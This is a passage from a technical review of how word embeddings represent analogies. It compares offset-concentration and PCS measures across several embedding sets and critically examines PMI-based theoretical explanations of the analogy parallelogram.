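| Mismatched relations, same group | 0.147 | 0.120 | 0.260 | 0.093 |
| Mismatched relations, different groups | 0.175 | 0.173 | 0.223 | 0.134 |
| Random first words | 0.090 | 0.075 | 0.204 | 0.069 |
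| Random second words | 0.063 | 0.060 | 0.137 | 0.059 |

With random words on both sides, the OCS was 0.000. Inflection is the only group in which the real pairs have the most parallel offsets. In the other three groups, unrelated pairs can have a higher OCS than real ones.

The reason is the distance between the two classes of words. Let G be the distance between the centres of the two classes, and let s² and e² be the average squared distances of the first and second words from their own centres. If the pairing is random, the cosine between two offsets is on average roughly

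G² / (G² + s² + e²).

With s² and e² both 0.7, raising G² from 0.2 to 0.4 raises the result from 0.125 to 0.22. Singular and plural nouns appear in similar contexts, so their classes are close together. Singular nouns and past-tense verbs are further apart, and this larger gap makes all the offsets more alike. Fournier and colleagues suggest the same explanation, that mismatched categories may lie further apart than matched ones.

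The formula also helps to explain why real pairs score higher than shuffled ones. Walk and walked share everything that distinguishes walking from other activities, and subtraction removes it. The offset between a mismatched pair like walk and accepted keeps the peculiarities of both verbs. For inflections, shuffling lowers the OCS from 0.295 to 0.111, so correct pairing accounts for most of the score. For encyclopedic facts, shuffling lowers it only from 0.198 to 0.170, so about six-sevenths of the concentration comes from the word classes alone.

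However, PCS does not completely remove the influence of within-pair similarity. Shuffling the partners leaves the sum of the offsets unchanged, so it barely changes the average dot product between them. True offsets have higher cosines mainly because they are shorter, since true partners are more similar than mismatched ones. Fournier and colleagues observe that relations with higher within-pair similarity also have a higher PCS, which they consider reasonable because two words that differ only by the relation ought to be similar in other ways. But it means that a relation can get a PCS above 0.5 fairly easily, as long as its two word classes lie apart and each word is somewhat closer to its own partner than to other words' partners.

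### Six sets of vectors, with and without the question words

The same study compared six published sets of vectors. Two were word2vec and GloVe. Another two, dict2vec and Numberbatch, also use knowledge from outside the text. Dict2vec uses dictionaries, and Numberbatch uses ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts and relations between words. The last two were the token vectors of the language models BERT and GPT-2, which are the fixed vectors the models look up for each word or word fragment before processing the context.

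The first number in each cell below is the usual 3CosAdd accuracy on BATS in per cent, with the question words excluded as answers. The second is the accuracy with all words allowed.

| Vectors | Inflection | Derivation | Encyclopedic facts | Dictionary relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 68.6 / 9.9 | 15.8 / 0.5 | 19.8 / 20.3 | 6.3 / 0.6 |
| GloVe | 64.5 / 22.4 | 16.7 / 2.2 | 28.1 / 12.2 | 8.0 / 0.8 |
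| dict2vec | 50.3 / 0.1 | 12.7 / 0.0 | 16.2 / 5.0 | 3.0 / 0.6 |
| Numberbatch | 36.0 / 22.6 | 6.0 / 2.9 | 5.6 / 6.6 | 0.4 / 0.6 |
| BERT tokens | 56.8 / 1.8 | 28.8 / 22.9 | 4.1 / 7.3 | 0.2 / 1.5 |
| GPT-2 tokens | 11.9 / 1.9 | 35.9 / 24.8 | 1.4 / 5.0 | 0.3 / 1.1 |

The word2vec vectors' accuracy on inflections falls from 68.6 to 9.9 per cent, although inflections have the most regular offsets of the four groups. This is expected, because an average cosine of 0.295 is high enough to pick out the right word among b's neighbours but not to rank it above b.

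For encyclopedic facts, word2vec scores slightly higher when all words are allowed as answers than when the question's own words are excluded. This is probably because many words in these relations share an answer. Snow and sugar are both white, for example, so excluding a*, the second word of the question, also excludes the right answer. When all words are allowed, the program can return a*, and Rogers and colleagues found that GloVe does so in up to nearly 30 per cent of encyclopedic questions. This counts as a success when a* happens to be correct, although a program that always repeated the second word would also get those questions right.

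Shared answers may not fully explain word2vec's encyclopedic score. In the other three groups, word2vec loses at least 85 per cent of its usual score. If it lost as much on the encyclopedic questions, about 17 of the 20.3 points would have to come from questions whose answer is the same as a*, or about one question in six. It is unclear whether that many questions share an answer. GloVe behaves more as expected and loses over half of its encyclopedic score.

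PCS ranks the vectors differently from the usual accuracy.

| Vectors | Inflection | Derivation | Encyclopedic facts | Dictionary relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numberbatch | 0.924 | 0.805 | 0.674 | 0.552 |
| GloVe | 0.860 | 0.710 | 0.623 | 0.550 |
| word2vec | 0.851 | 0.679 | 0.559 | 0.539 |
| BERT tokens | 0.821 | 0.632 | 0.569 | 0.517 |
| dict2vec | 0.700 | 0.630 | 0.628 | 0.534 |
| GPT-2 tokens | 0.651 | 0.732 | 0.513 | 0.508 |

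Numberbatch is second to last on the usual inflection score but has the highest PCS in all four groups. Anyone who chose vectors by their analogy score would have rejected the ones with the most consistent offsets. But Numberbatch is weaker evidence than GloVe or word2vec for the 2013 claim that such regularities arise from text alone, because part of its information comes from a database of relations between words.

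GPT-2's token vectors have the lowest PCS for three groups, but for derivations their PCS is second only to Numberbatch's, and their usual and honest scores are the best. BERT's token vectors have the second-best scores on derivations but a lower PCS than word2vec's.

The usual score and PCS also rank the relations differently. By the usual score, word2vec, GloVe and dict2vec do better on encyclopedic facts than on derivations. By PCS, all six sets of vectors represent derivations better. Fournier and colleagues think the high encyclopedic scores are probably an artefact of how the word classes are arranged. In word2vec, GloVe, dict2vec and Numberbatch, encyclopedic facts have a higher OCS than derivations but a lower PCS.

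GloVe's vectors for dictionary relations are an extreme example of the difference between the two measures. Their OCS is 0.004, so the offsets are perpendicular on average, but their PCS is 0.550, slightly above chance. A PCS above 0.5 therefore does not show that the offsets share one direction. In *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies*, Fournier and Dunbar (2021) conclude that the directions are, overall, closer to perpendicular than to parallel, but more parallel than those of unmatched pairs.

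Vectors trained later gave similar scores. In *Contrastive Loss is All You Need to Recover Analogies as Parallel Lines*, Ri, Lee and Verma (2023) trained skip-gram, GloVe and a model of their own on a 2023 copy of Wikipedia, with 300 entries per vector. On BATS, the PCS was 0.675 for skip-gram, 0.667 for GloVe and 0.677 for their model, compared with an average of 0.657 for the four word2vec values above.

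Ri and colleagues describe analogies as parallel lines, a weaker condition than a parallelogram because the two offsets can differ in length. A parallelogram also implies two relations. This makes sense for man, woman, king and queen, since man differs from king as woman differs from queen. For run, running, scream and screaming, only the step to the *-ing* form is a recognisable relation.

"Parallel" is still a generous word for what they measured. They report the average cosine between each offset and the mean direction of its relation, which was 0.433 for skip-gram and 0.423 for GloVe. This measure is higher than the OCS because each offset helps to determine the mean direction. Fournier and colleagues derived the connection for N pairs:

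mean similarity = √(1/N + OCS × (N − 1)/N).

Fifty unrelated offsets would score 0.14. A score of 0.433 corresponds to an OCS of about 0.17, or an angle of 80 degrees between two typical offsets. The older word2vec vectors also have an average OCS of 0.17 over the four groups.

*On the Information Content of Predictions in Word Analogy Tests* (2022) uses information theory to estimate how much the example pair adds to a prediction of the answer. It concludes that the example pair matters much less than the closeness of the words, even if the vectors capture regularities. In one subset of its tests the estimate was negative, meaning the example pair made the answer harder to predict. Inflections had the second-highest estimate among the BATS groups, which broadly agrees with their high PCS.

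### Clustering and classifying the offsets

Before PCS existed, Vylomova, Rimell and colleagues studied the offsets themselves in *Take and Took, Gaggle and Goose, Book and Read* (2015). They collected 12,458 word pairs from 15 relations, including kinds (*animal : dog*), parts (*airplane : cockpit*), verb forms, the prefix *re-* and collective nouns (*army : ants*). They left out synonyms because synonymy has no direction.

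Vylomova and colleagues first gave the offsets, without labels, to a clustering program that groups similar vectors. If each relation had one constant offset, each would form its own cluster. They measured the agreement between clusters and relations with V-measure, which is 1 if each cluster contains one relation and each relation falls into one cluster. The Google News vectors scored about 0.36, GloVe and compressed count vectors about 0.31, and two older sets of neural vectors about 0.21. Vylomova and colleagues found this encouraging because the best systems in a competition on grouping word senses had scored under 0.2, but even the highest score was far below 1.

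The researchers measured how scattered each relation's pairs were with an entropy score, which is 0 if all the pairs fall into one cluster and 1 if every pair has its own cluster. With the Google News vectors, plurals and the three verb inflections scored between 0.05 and 0.09, while kinds, parts, causes and the other relations of meaning scored between 0.40 and 0.49.

The clustering mistakes show that the offsets contain more than the relation between two words. About 90 per cent of the pairs like *accept : accepts* landed in one cluster, and most of the exceptions were pairs like *study : studies* and *run : runs*, whose words can be nouns or verbs. Part–whole pairs split by topic, with separate clusters for weapons, dwellings and vehicles. Most of the collective nouns landed in a mixed cluster of pairs whose second word was an animal, such as *ambush : tigers*, because the animal's meaning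 affected the offset more than the relation did.

In a second experiment, Vylomova and colleagues trained a classifier to identify a word pair's relation from its offset, using nine relations and the Google News vectors. On pairs held out from training, the classifier had an F-score of 0.97. The F-score combines precision (the share of pairs assigned to a relation that belong to it) and recall (the share of a relation's pairs that the classifier finds). Parts and kinds, which had been scattered over many clusters, scored 0.97 and 0.93. The prefix *re-* scored lower, at 0.82, partly because of pairs like *union : reunion*, where *union* mostly occurs in text about trade unions and *reunion* in text about social gatherings.

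These scores are less impressive than they look. The classifier was linear, which means that it multiplies the offset by a fixed vector u for each relation and adds a constant. Since

u · (w₂ − w₁) = u · w₂ − u · w₁,

each word contributes to the result separately, and nothing depends on whether the two belong together. A linear classifier can learn that the first word is a base verb and the second a past tense, but it cannot learn to prefer *take : took* to *take : knew* in general. Every pair in the test belonged to one of the nine relations, so recognising the two kinds of words was enough.

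The harder version of the test added an equal number of random word pairs. The researchers trained a separate classifier for each relation, this time a non-linear one without the same limitation. Precision fell sharply for several relations. The classifiers accepted *turn : took* as a past tense and *have : works* as a third-person form. According to Vylomova and colleagues, they had learned grammar but not which forms belong to the same verb.

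They then added two kinds of negative examples to the training data. Opposite pairs had the two words in reverse order, and shuffled pairs combined the first word of one pair with the second word of another pair of the same relation. Like the shuffled pairs in PCS, which came five years later, these force the classifier to learn something other than the two word classes. The table gives precision and recall in per cent.

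| Relation | Precision, without | Recall, without | Precision, with | Recall, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole and part | 13 | 96 | 95 | 84 |
| Collective noun | 43 | 74 | 97 | 41 |
| Object and action (*zip : coat*) | 44 | 98 | 93 | 90 |
| Third-person verb | 75 | 100 | 93 | 93 |
| Past tense | 94 | 86 | 97 | 84 |
| Kind (*animal : dog*) | 95 | 92 | 99 | 84 |
| Prefix *re-* | 100 | 29 | 100 | 13 |

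For part-whole pairs, the classifier went from accepting mostly wrong pairs to accepting almost only right ones, and it still found 84 per cent of the real pairs. This is good evidence that offsets contain more information than the classes of the two words, at least for some relations. But for *re-* and collective nouns, the stricter classifier missed most of the real pairs. It recognised *herd : horses* but rejected *run : salmon* and *singular : boar*. The test set contained only real and random pairs, so it does not directly measure how often the classifier would accept a shuffled pair.

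Some of this success might come from memorizing individual words. If *animal : cat*, *animal : dog* and *animal : pig* are all in the training data, a classifier can do well by accepting any pair that begins with *animal*. Vylomova and colleagues therefore split the vocabulary so that no test word had appeared in training, and added up to five times as many random pairs as real ones to the test set. When the classifier was trained without negative examples, its precision fell quickly as the number of random pairs grew. Training with negative examples nearly stopped this decline but greatly reduced recall. It still gave the higher F-score when the test set had the most random pairs. Offsets thus carry some information about relations between words absent from training, but the classifier has to reject many real pairs to avoid accepting false ones.

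## Mathematical explanations from word co-occurrence

Word2vec's training objective has no term for analogies, so if the offsets of a relation are even weakly parallel, the cause must be in the text. Several groups have tried to derive the analogy parallelogram from how often words occur near each other. Most of their proofs use pointwise mutual information (PMI), which the dot products of word and context vectors approximate. Their other assumptions differ, and researchers have since checked many of them.

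### Equal ratios of probabilities

The basic idea comes from Pennington and colleagues. Let p(x|king) be the probability that a randomly chosen neighbour of *king* is the word x. They proposed that king is to queen as man is to woman when

p(x|king) / p(x|queen) = p(x|man) / p(x|woman)

holds approximately for every word x. Arora, Li and colleagues (2015), in *RAND-WALK*, find this intuitive, since both ratios should be near 1 for neutral words such as *food*, above 1 for *he* and *Henry*, and below 1 for *she* and *dress*. The table gives invented counts per 10,000 neighbours.

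| Neighbour x | Near king | Near queen | Ratio | Near man | Near woman | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| he | 200 | 50 | 4 | 320 | 80 | 4 |
| she | 40 | 160 | 0.25 | 60 | 240 | 0.25 |
| throne | 40 | 40 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| album | 1 | 10 | 0.1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

The condition holds for every word here except *album*, which occurs near *queen* because of the rock band.

It takes only a few lines to get from the ratios to a parallelogram. PMI(king, x) is the logarithm of p(x|king)/p(x), so p(x) cancels when we subtract one PMI value from another:

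PMI(king, x) − PMI(queen, x) = log [p(x|king) / p(x|queen)].

The same is true of man and woman. If the ratios agree for every x, king's row of PMI values minus queen's row equals man's row minus woman's row. The four rows then form a parallelogram in a space with one axis for each word in the vocabulary. In the example, king − man + woman matches queen exactly on three axes and differs from it by ln 10 (about 2.3) on the *album* axis.

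Now suppose that the trained vectors reproduce PMI exactly, up to the constant log k, which also cancels. Then

(king − queen − man + woman) · c = 0

for the context vector c of every word. If the context vectors span the space, only the zero vector is at right angles to all of them, so the four word vectors form a parallelogram too. Every step also works in reverse. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2018), in *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies*, wrote out this proof for skip-gram with negative sampling, and they point out that Pennington and colleagues had only conjectured the result.

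Because the proof works in both directions, the ratio condition is the parallelogram restated in terms of probabilities. This equivalence is useful because one can check the ratios in a corpus without training anything, but it does not explain why the ratios should be equal in real text. Arora and colleagues make a related criticism of GloVe, that Pennington's group assumed that differences between vectors correspond to ratios of probabilities, and so assumed the linear structure they wanted to explain.

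### What compression loses

The proof needs exact PMI values, which short vectors only approximate. When Arora and colleagues fitted short vectors to PMI values from Wikipedia, the weighted average error was 17 per cent. Choosing the answer to an analogy question involves six dot products, each with its own error, and the gap between the best answer and the runner-up is usually smaller than these errors. In principle the errors could make the arithmetic fail every time, so a proof for exact PMI does not explain why short vectors get any analogies right.

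The argument in *Analogies Explained* (Allen and Hospedales, 2019) also requires that compressing the sum of two PMI rows give nearly the same result as compressing each row and then adding. The two results are identical for ordinary least squares, which compresses a row by multiplying it by a fixed matrix. Word2vec's compression is not linear, but Allen and Hospedales assume that it is close enough.

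Fournier and Dunbar checked this on text8, a corpus of 100 million characters from Wikipedia. They chose unusual training settings to bring word2vec as close as possible to a direct factorisation of PMI, with 500 entries per vector, one noise word per real pair and no skipping of common words. For each of the 10,000 most frequent words, they compared the trained vector with the one that the linear formula predicts. Most correlations were between 0.5 and 0.8, and the mean was 0.64. The correlation for *king* was among the highest, at 0.825. They concluded that the relation may be linear enough for the theory. It is probably less linear with the usual settings.

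Any linear compression also discards differences between PMI rows that lie in certain directions, so the short vectors of four words can form a parallelogram even when the words' PMI rows do not. Allen and Hospedales count this as a source of false positives.

Losing information can also help if most of it is noise. With 3CosAdd, Levy and Goldberg's uncompressed count vectors did worse than skip-gram vectors trained on the same text. Arora and colleagues set out to explain why low-dimensional vectors do better.

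### A random walk through topics

Arora and colleagues begin with a model of how text is generated. At each moment, a hidden discourse vector c represents the topic of the text. It changes in small random steps, so neighbouring words have nearly the same topic. The probability of writing word w is proportional to exp(c · v_w), where v_w is the word's vector.

The probability of a word w is exp(c · v_w) divided by Z_c, the sum of the same expression over the whole vocabulary. This sum usually makes such models hard to analyse. The main assumption is that word vectors are spread evenly in all directions, though their lengths may vary. About the same number of words then lie in the direction of c wherever it points, and Arora and colleagues prove that Z_c is nearly the same number, Z, for almost every topic.

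The rest is a short calculation. The discourse vector hardly changes between two neighbouring words w and w′, so the probability of seeing both is about the average of exp(c · (v_w + v_w′)) over all topics, divided by Z². For vectors with d entries, c · u is approximately normally distributed with variance ‖u‖²/d, and the average of its exponential is exp(‖u‖²/2d). Therefore

log p(w, w′) ≈ ‖v_w + v_w′‖²/2d − 2 log Z,

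log p(w) ≈ ‖v_w‖²/2d − log Z.

Subtracting log p(w) and log p(w′) from log p(w, w′) leaves

PMI(w, w′) ≈ v_w · v_w′ / d.

Levy and Goldberg had derived a similar formula only for vectors with very many dimensions. This one holds for vectors with few dimensions, but its error can be as large as the PMI value itself.

For analogies, Arora and colleagues assume the ratio condition, with noise. For every pair (a, b) of a relation, p(x|a)/p(x|b) equals a number that depends on the relation and on x, multiplied by an error specific to the pair. Taking logarithms gives one linear equation in the offset v_a − v_b for each word x. A vocabulary of n words therefore gives n equations for the d entries of the offset, and solving them is a regression in which most of the noise averages out. Relative to the signal, the noise falls to about √(d/n) of its original level, which is 0.066 for the 300-entry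 vectors and 68,430 words in their experiments.

This explains why low-dimensional vectors can outperform high-dimensional ones, but only if the noise is unrelated to the directions along which word vectors vary. That is doubtful for the errors that matter most. *Album*, *guitar* and *concert* have similar vectors, and all occur near *queen* more often than the relation predicts. Low-dimensional vectors can represent this pattern of errors, so the regression would not remove it.

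Arora and colleagues tested the model on three billion words of Wikipedia, using vectors fitted to its formulas. For 1,000 random topics, Z_c was mostly within 10 per cent of its mean. The squared length of a word's vector correlated at 0.75 with the logarithm of the word's frequency, as the formula for log p(w) predicts, though the correlation was much weaker for word2vec and GloVe. On the Google set, the vectors scored 71 per cent, compared with 70 for skip-gram and 73 for GloVe.

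They also tested the claim about directions, which Levy and Goldberg had questioned. For each relation in the Google set, they computed the direction that best fits all the offsets, then the cosine between each offset and that direction. The average cosine was 0.51, and the averages for the 14 relations ranged from 0.35 to 0.72. The average cosine with the second-best direction was only 0.035, so they concluded that each relation has one direction and that the rest of each offset resembles random noise.

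The figures support the theory less than that suggests. If an offset is a shared vector plus noise at right angles to it, a cosine of 0.51 means that the noise is about 1.7 times as long as the shared part, whereas the theory predicts small noise. The average of 0.035 is mostly a consequence of the method, because when all offsets have similar positive components along the best direction, their components along the second-best must nearly cancel out. Individual offsets did vary along the second-best direction, with a standard deviation of 0.20 to 0.30. The offsets were also not compared with those of shuffled pairs, so some of the 0.51 may reflect the difference between word classes.

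Replacing a question's offset with the direction estimated from a cluster of similar offsets raised the score on the Google set from 71 to 79 per cent. Arora and colleagues call this cheating, because it learns from the other questions. A version that uses only one question, and finds similar offsets among the neighbours of its words, raised scores by about three points on average.

Critics have mostly targeted the assumption that word vectors are evenly spread. In *The strange geometry of skip-gram with negative sampling*, Mimno and Thompson (2017) trained 50-dimensional skip-gram vectors on Wikipedia text and found that they all pointed in roughly the same direction, inside a narrow cone. GloVe vectors did not. The cone comes from negative sampling, and increasing the number of noise words from 1 to 15 aligned the vectors more closely with their mean.

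Arora and colleagues had anticipated some doubt and offered a weaker requirement, that the vectors be spread widely enough in every direction. By their measure, skip-gram vectors meet it, with a typical spread about three times the smallest. This is compatible with the cone, since vectors can heavily favour one direction and still be well spread in the others. A shared direction also harms analogies less than it harms the model, because subtracting one word vector from another removes whatever all words have in common.

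The eigenvalues of the PMI table are harder to reconcile with the assumption that word vectors are evenly spread. An eigenvalue measures how much of a table one principal direction accounts for. Evenly spread vectors would give the table d equal eigenvalues, but the eigenvalues of real PMI tables vary widely, according to *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025). Later models of analogies start from these unequal eigenvalues.

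Allen and Hospedales object to another assumption, that a word has the same vector whether it is the centre of a window or a neighbour. The PMI table would then consist of dot products within one set of vectors, so it could not have negative eigenvalues. PMI tables from typical corpora do have negative eigenvalues.

### Adding words in a corpus with equal frequencies

Gittens, Achlioptas and Mahoney (2017), in *Skip-Gram – Zipf + Uniform = Vector Additivity*, assume nothing about how word vectors are distributed. They ask when adding two word vectors gives the vector of a word that combines both meanings, as in man + royal = king. Their proof uses the full skip-gram model, in which p(x|c), the probability of neighbour x given centre word c, is proportional to exp(u_c · v_x), where u_c is the vector of c and v_x is the vector of x.

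They define a word c as a paraphrase of the words c₁ and c₂ if the same neighbours occur around c as around c₁ and c₂ together, or as nearly the same as possible. In skip-gram, the words of a window are independent of each other once the centre word is given, and Bayes' rule then yields

p(x|c₁, c₂) ∝ p(x|c₁) p(x|c₂) / p(x).

If every word in the vocabulary is equally frequent, p(x) is a constant and drops out. The remaining expression is proportional to exp((u₁ + u₂) · v_x), which is the distribution that a word with the vector u₁ + u₂ would have. The paraphrase of c₁ and c₂ therefore has the vector u₁ + u₂. If frequencies differ, finding the paraphrase's vector requires solving a system of non-linear equations.

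Analogies follow in two lines. Let R stand for whatever distinguishes man from woman. If man paraphrases {woman, R} and king paraphrases {queen, R}, then

man = woman + R and king = queen + R,

so queen = king − man + woman. R cancels, which means that it need not be an actual word.

Real word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the tenth most common word is about ten times as frequent as the hundredth. Gittens and colleagues admit that their assumption of equal frequencies is unrealistic. In its defence, they cite a finding by Mikolov and colleagues that additivity improves when common words are skipped in training, which makes word frequencies more equal.

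Allen and Hospedales note that negative sampling does not learn the conditional probabilities that the proof requires. Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that there are far more sets of words than single words, so most sets cannot have an exact paraphrase. Gittens and colleagues accept that exact paraphrases are often unavailable, and instead choose the word whose vector makes the smallest angle with the sum of the set's word vectors.

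The objection about negative sampling can be used to strengthen the theory. If the vectors factorise PMI, then p(x|c) is proportional to p(x) exp(u_c · v_x). Substituting this into the formula for two words gives a result proportional to p(x) exp((u₁ + u₂) · v_x), which is the distribution of a word with the vector u₁ + u₂. The proof no longer needs equal word frequencies, but it still assumes that c₁ and c₂ are independent given x, which is false for many pairs of words.

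*The Mechanism of Additive Composition* (2015) instead derives additivity from Zipf's law and a similar law for co-occurrences. When two word vectors are added, each has a part for the contexts the words share and a part for the contexts they don't. The unshared parts are nearly independent, so they tend to cancel out in the sum, leaving the shared part. The theory also suggests that singular value decomposition is a good way to compress vectors while preserving additivity. However, it is about phrase vectors rather than analogies.

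### Equal distances and csPMI

Ethayarajh and colleagues looked for a statistic that every pair of a relation should share if the arithmetic holds. They call it co-occurrence shifted PMI, or csPMI:

csPMI(x, y) = PMI(x, y) + log p(x, y).

In the invented corpus of a million pairs, king and throne occur together 40 times. Their PMI is 3.0 and log p is −10.1, so their csPMI is −7.1. A pair with the same PMI that occurs together a tenth as often has a csPMI of −9.4.

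csPMI is related to the distance between two vectors. Suppose that every word's context vector is its word vector multiplied by the same positive number λ, and that the dot products reproduce PMI exactly. Then

−λ‖x − y‖² = 2 PMI(x, y) − PMI(x, x) − PMI(y, y).

PMI(x, x) measures how often a word occurs near itself. If p(x, x) = ρ p(x) with the same ρ for every word, the right-hand side simplifies to csPMI(x, y) − 2 log ρ, so two pairs have the same csPMI exactly when their offsets have the same length.

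The theorem is that a linear analogy holds for a set of word pairs if and only if

- every pair in the set has the same csPMI,
- any two pairs (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂) satisfy csPMI(x₁, x₂) = csPMI(y₁, y₂), and
- the four words of any two pairs lie in one plane, which one can check from the rows of the PMI table.

For king and queen, this means that man is as far from woman as king is from queen, and man is as far from king as woman is from queen. Allen and Hospedales had objected that equal opposite sides do not guarantee a parallelogram in more than two dimensions, because the four points may not lie in one plane. The coplanarity condition rules out that case.

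Even so, the conditions are not sufficient, because a crossed quadrilateral also has equal opposite sides. If man is at (0, 0), woman at (1, 1), king at (3, 1) and queen at (4, 0), the four points lie in a plane, both gender offsets have length √2, and both offsets from commoner to royal have length √10. But the gender offsets are perpendicular, (1, 1) and (1, −1), and king − man + woman is (4, 2) instead of (4, 0). The proof does not cover this case, and excluding it would require a further condition on the diagonals. The other half of the theorem still holds, so if a linear analogy is exact, the csPMI values must be equal.

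The assumption about context vectors is the weakest for skip-gram. Mimno and Thompson found that skip-gram's context vectors point almost the opposite way from its word vectors, while GloVe's two sets are noisy copies of each other. The theorem also explicitly excludes reflections, in which some entries of the context vector have the opposite sign from those of the word vector. *Context Vectors are Reflections of Word Vectors in Half the Dimensions* (2019) argues for this arrangement. The reflected entries would count negatively in the formula for −λ‖x − y‖², so csPMI would no longer measure distance. Ethayarajh and colleagues reply that idealised conditions can have explanatory value without holding exactly. The proof for the ratio condition does not need the assumption about context vectors.

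"Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies" tests several consequences of its csPMI theorem on Wikipedia. Among words that occur near themselves, p(w, w) and p(w) had a correlation of 0.825, which supports a constant ρ only approximately. For random word pairs, the squared distance between skip-gram vectors had a correlation of 0.50 with negative csPMI, where the theorem predicts an exact linear relationship.

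Their main evidence is a comparison across the 14 relations of the Google set. If equal csPMI values make an analogy hold, relations whose values vary less should have higher accuracy. The table shows six of the 14.

| Relation | Variance of csPMI | Median co-occurrences per pair | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common capitals | 0.35 | 3,436.5 | 95.4 |
| Plural nouns | 0.59 | 342.5 | 87.7 |
| Past tense | 1.02 | 444 | 65.1 |
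| Nationality adjective | 1.65 | 3,147 | 91.8 |
| Man–woman | 2.90 | 1,855 | 83.6 |
| Currency | 4.01 | 19 | 9.2 |

The correlation between variance and accuracy is −0.70 over all 14 relations and −0.57 without currency. A word pair that occurs together only 19 times has an unreliable csPMI and probably poorly trained vectors, so rarity could cause both the high variance and the low accuracy. Ethayarajh and colleagues attribute the currency result to rarity.

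They argue that other failures come from words with several meanings, because csPMI counts all of a word's senses even if only one is relevant to the analogy. Their example is *open : closed :: high : low*, which makes sense to a reader but is unlikely to work with vectors.

They also give three reasons why analogies hold despite the errors of real training. First, an analogy involves few word pairs compared with the size of the PMI table. Second, most of those pairs are frequent, and frequent pairs have smaller errors. Third, the test requires only that the answer be the nearest word once the question words are excluded. The third reason explains the usual score, but it gives no reason to expect an actual parallelogram.

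### Analogies as paraphrases

Allen and Hospedales take the idea of paraphrase from Gittens and colleagues, but they drop the assumption that words are equally frequent and keep track of every error. In their account, *king* paraphrases {*man*, *royal*} if the words around *king* have the same distribution as the words around *man* and *royal* when both appear in the same window. Adding *royal* turns *man* into *king* and *woman* into *queen*. They subtract a word from one side by adding it to the other.

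They define an analogy as two such transformations that use the same added and subtracted words. They then show that these words can always be taken from either pair. To get from *man* to *king*, one can add *queen* and subtract *woman*, so {man, queen} must paraphrase {king, woman}.

The result is an equation for every neighbour x, with initials for the four words:

PMI(Q, x) = PMI(K, x) − PMI(M, x) + PMI(W, x) + ρ(x) + [σ_KW(x) − σ_QM(x)] − [τ_KW − τ_QM].

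It contains three kinds of error.

- The paraphrase error, ρ(x) = log [p(x|Q, M) / p(x|K, W)], compares the words around *queen* and *man* together with the words around *king* and *woman* together. It is zero if x is equally likely near both pairs.
- The conditional independence error uses σ_KW(x) = log [p(K, W|x) / (p(K|x) p(W|x))]. This is zero if, near x, the presence of *king* makes *woman* neither more nor less likely. σ_QM is the same for *queen* and *man*.
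- The independence error uses τ_KW = log [p(K, W) / (p(K) p(W))], which is the PMI of *king* and *woman*, and τ_QM, the PMI of *queen* and *man*. It is the same for every x.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that x is *crown* and its PMI is 2.5 with king, 0.1 with man and 0.3 with woman. The arithmetic gives 2.5 − 0.1 + 0.3 = 2.7 for queen. Let ρ be 0.1, σ_KW 0.7, σ_QM 0.5, τ_KW 0.5 and τ_QM 0.4. The errors add up to 0.1 + 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.2, so the true value for queen is 2.9. Four of the five terms are larger than the total error, but they come in pairs that partly cancel. Allen and Hospedales expect this cancellation when the two word pairs have similar dependence. A one-word paraphrase such as king = man + royal has no matching terms to cancel.

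The constant log k from negative sampling also cancels because each side of the paraphrase has two words, which explains why this shift does not spoil analogies in word2vec. In a one-word paraphrase, the constant remains as an additional error.

The equation follows from the definition of PMI and holds for any four words with non-zero probabilities, so it also holds if *cabbage* replaces *queen*. It explains analogies only if the errors are small for real analogies and large for wrong answers. As evidence, Allen and Hospedales give one plot for king and queen, made with text8, in which the total error is smallest for *queen* and unrelated words lie further away. They also define an analogy by the distribution of surrounding words, so experiments are needed to test whether the pairs that people consider analogous meet their definition.

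### The test of the paraphrase account

Fournier and Dunbar did that experiment with the questions of BATS, and the results counted against the theory. Only 16 per cent of the two-word sets they looked for in text8, such as *king* and *woman*, ever occurred together in a window of five words. For the rest, the errors are undefined. Allen and Hospedales had foreseen this problem and assumed a corpus and window large enough to avoid it. But Fournier and Dunbar's word2vec vectors, trained on the same text with the same window, reached the usual accuracy on BATS, so that accuracy apparently does not depend on words such as *king* and *woman* occurring together.

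They then measured the errors wherever they could, replacing undefined logarithms with large constants. The length of the paraphrase error vector was between 97 and 432 for the 30 relations they report. The other errors together were larger, between 514 and 1,302. The error sizes were fairly similar across relations, although accuracy on the analogy test varies greatly from one relation to another.

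To test whether the paraphrase error is small enough to pick out the correct answer, they formed all 100 million pairs from the 10,000 most frequent words and ranked them by how closely each one paraphrases a given set. If paraphrase explains analogies, {man, queen} should rank near the top for {king, woman}. The average rank of the correct pair was about 727,000 for the best relation and 52 million for the worst. Even among only the pairs that contain one of the correct words, the correct pair ranked very low.

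A random pair would rank around 50 million on average, so for most relations the correct pair does much better than chance, but it still ranks far too low to explain how the arithmetic finds a single word. Text8 is a small corpus for counting triples of words, so many of the measured errors may be sampling noise. Fournier and Dunbar also measured the errors before compression, which Allen and Hospedales expect to shrink some of them. A larger corpus might therefore produce results that fit the theory better. But so far, the only evidence that a small paraphrase error makes analogies succeed is the single plot for king and queen.

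### Exact parallelograms and weak directions

Fournier and Dunbar raise an objection that applies to all of these theories. The usual analogy score, 3CosAdd, depends on more than parallel offsets. A theory that explains the score may therefore explain something of little interest, such as the closeness of *king* and *queen*, or may attribute success to parallel offsets when they contribute little to it. Fournier and Dunbar conclude that even a correct explanation of the score would be unsatisfying, because the test is not a useful measure.

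The objection applies to the evidence for the proofs but not to the proofs themselves, whose conclusions are about offsets rather than scores. Arora and colleagues and Ethayarajh and colleagues both present accuracy on the Google set as support. Of the four groups, only Arora's measured how parallel the offsets are, and it did not use shuffled pairs as a control.

The proofs also predict more regularity than real embeddings show. If the ratio condition held and the vectors reproduced PMI exactly, all offsets of a relation would have a cosine of 1 with each other, and the nearest-word claim would be true. The average cosines that Fournier and colleagues measured are far lower, even for inflections. The csPMI theorem also requires the four words of an analogy to lie in one plane, which Fournier and Dunbar consider unlikely when the offsets are so far from parallel. An explanation has to account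 for a weak common direction that is clearest for inflections and almost absent for synonyms and opposites.

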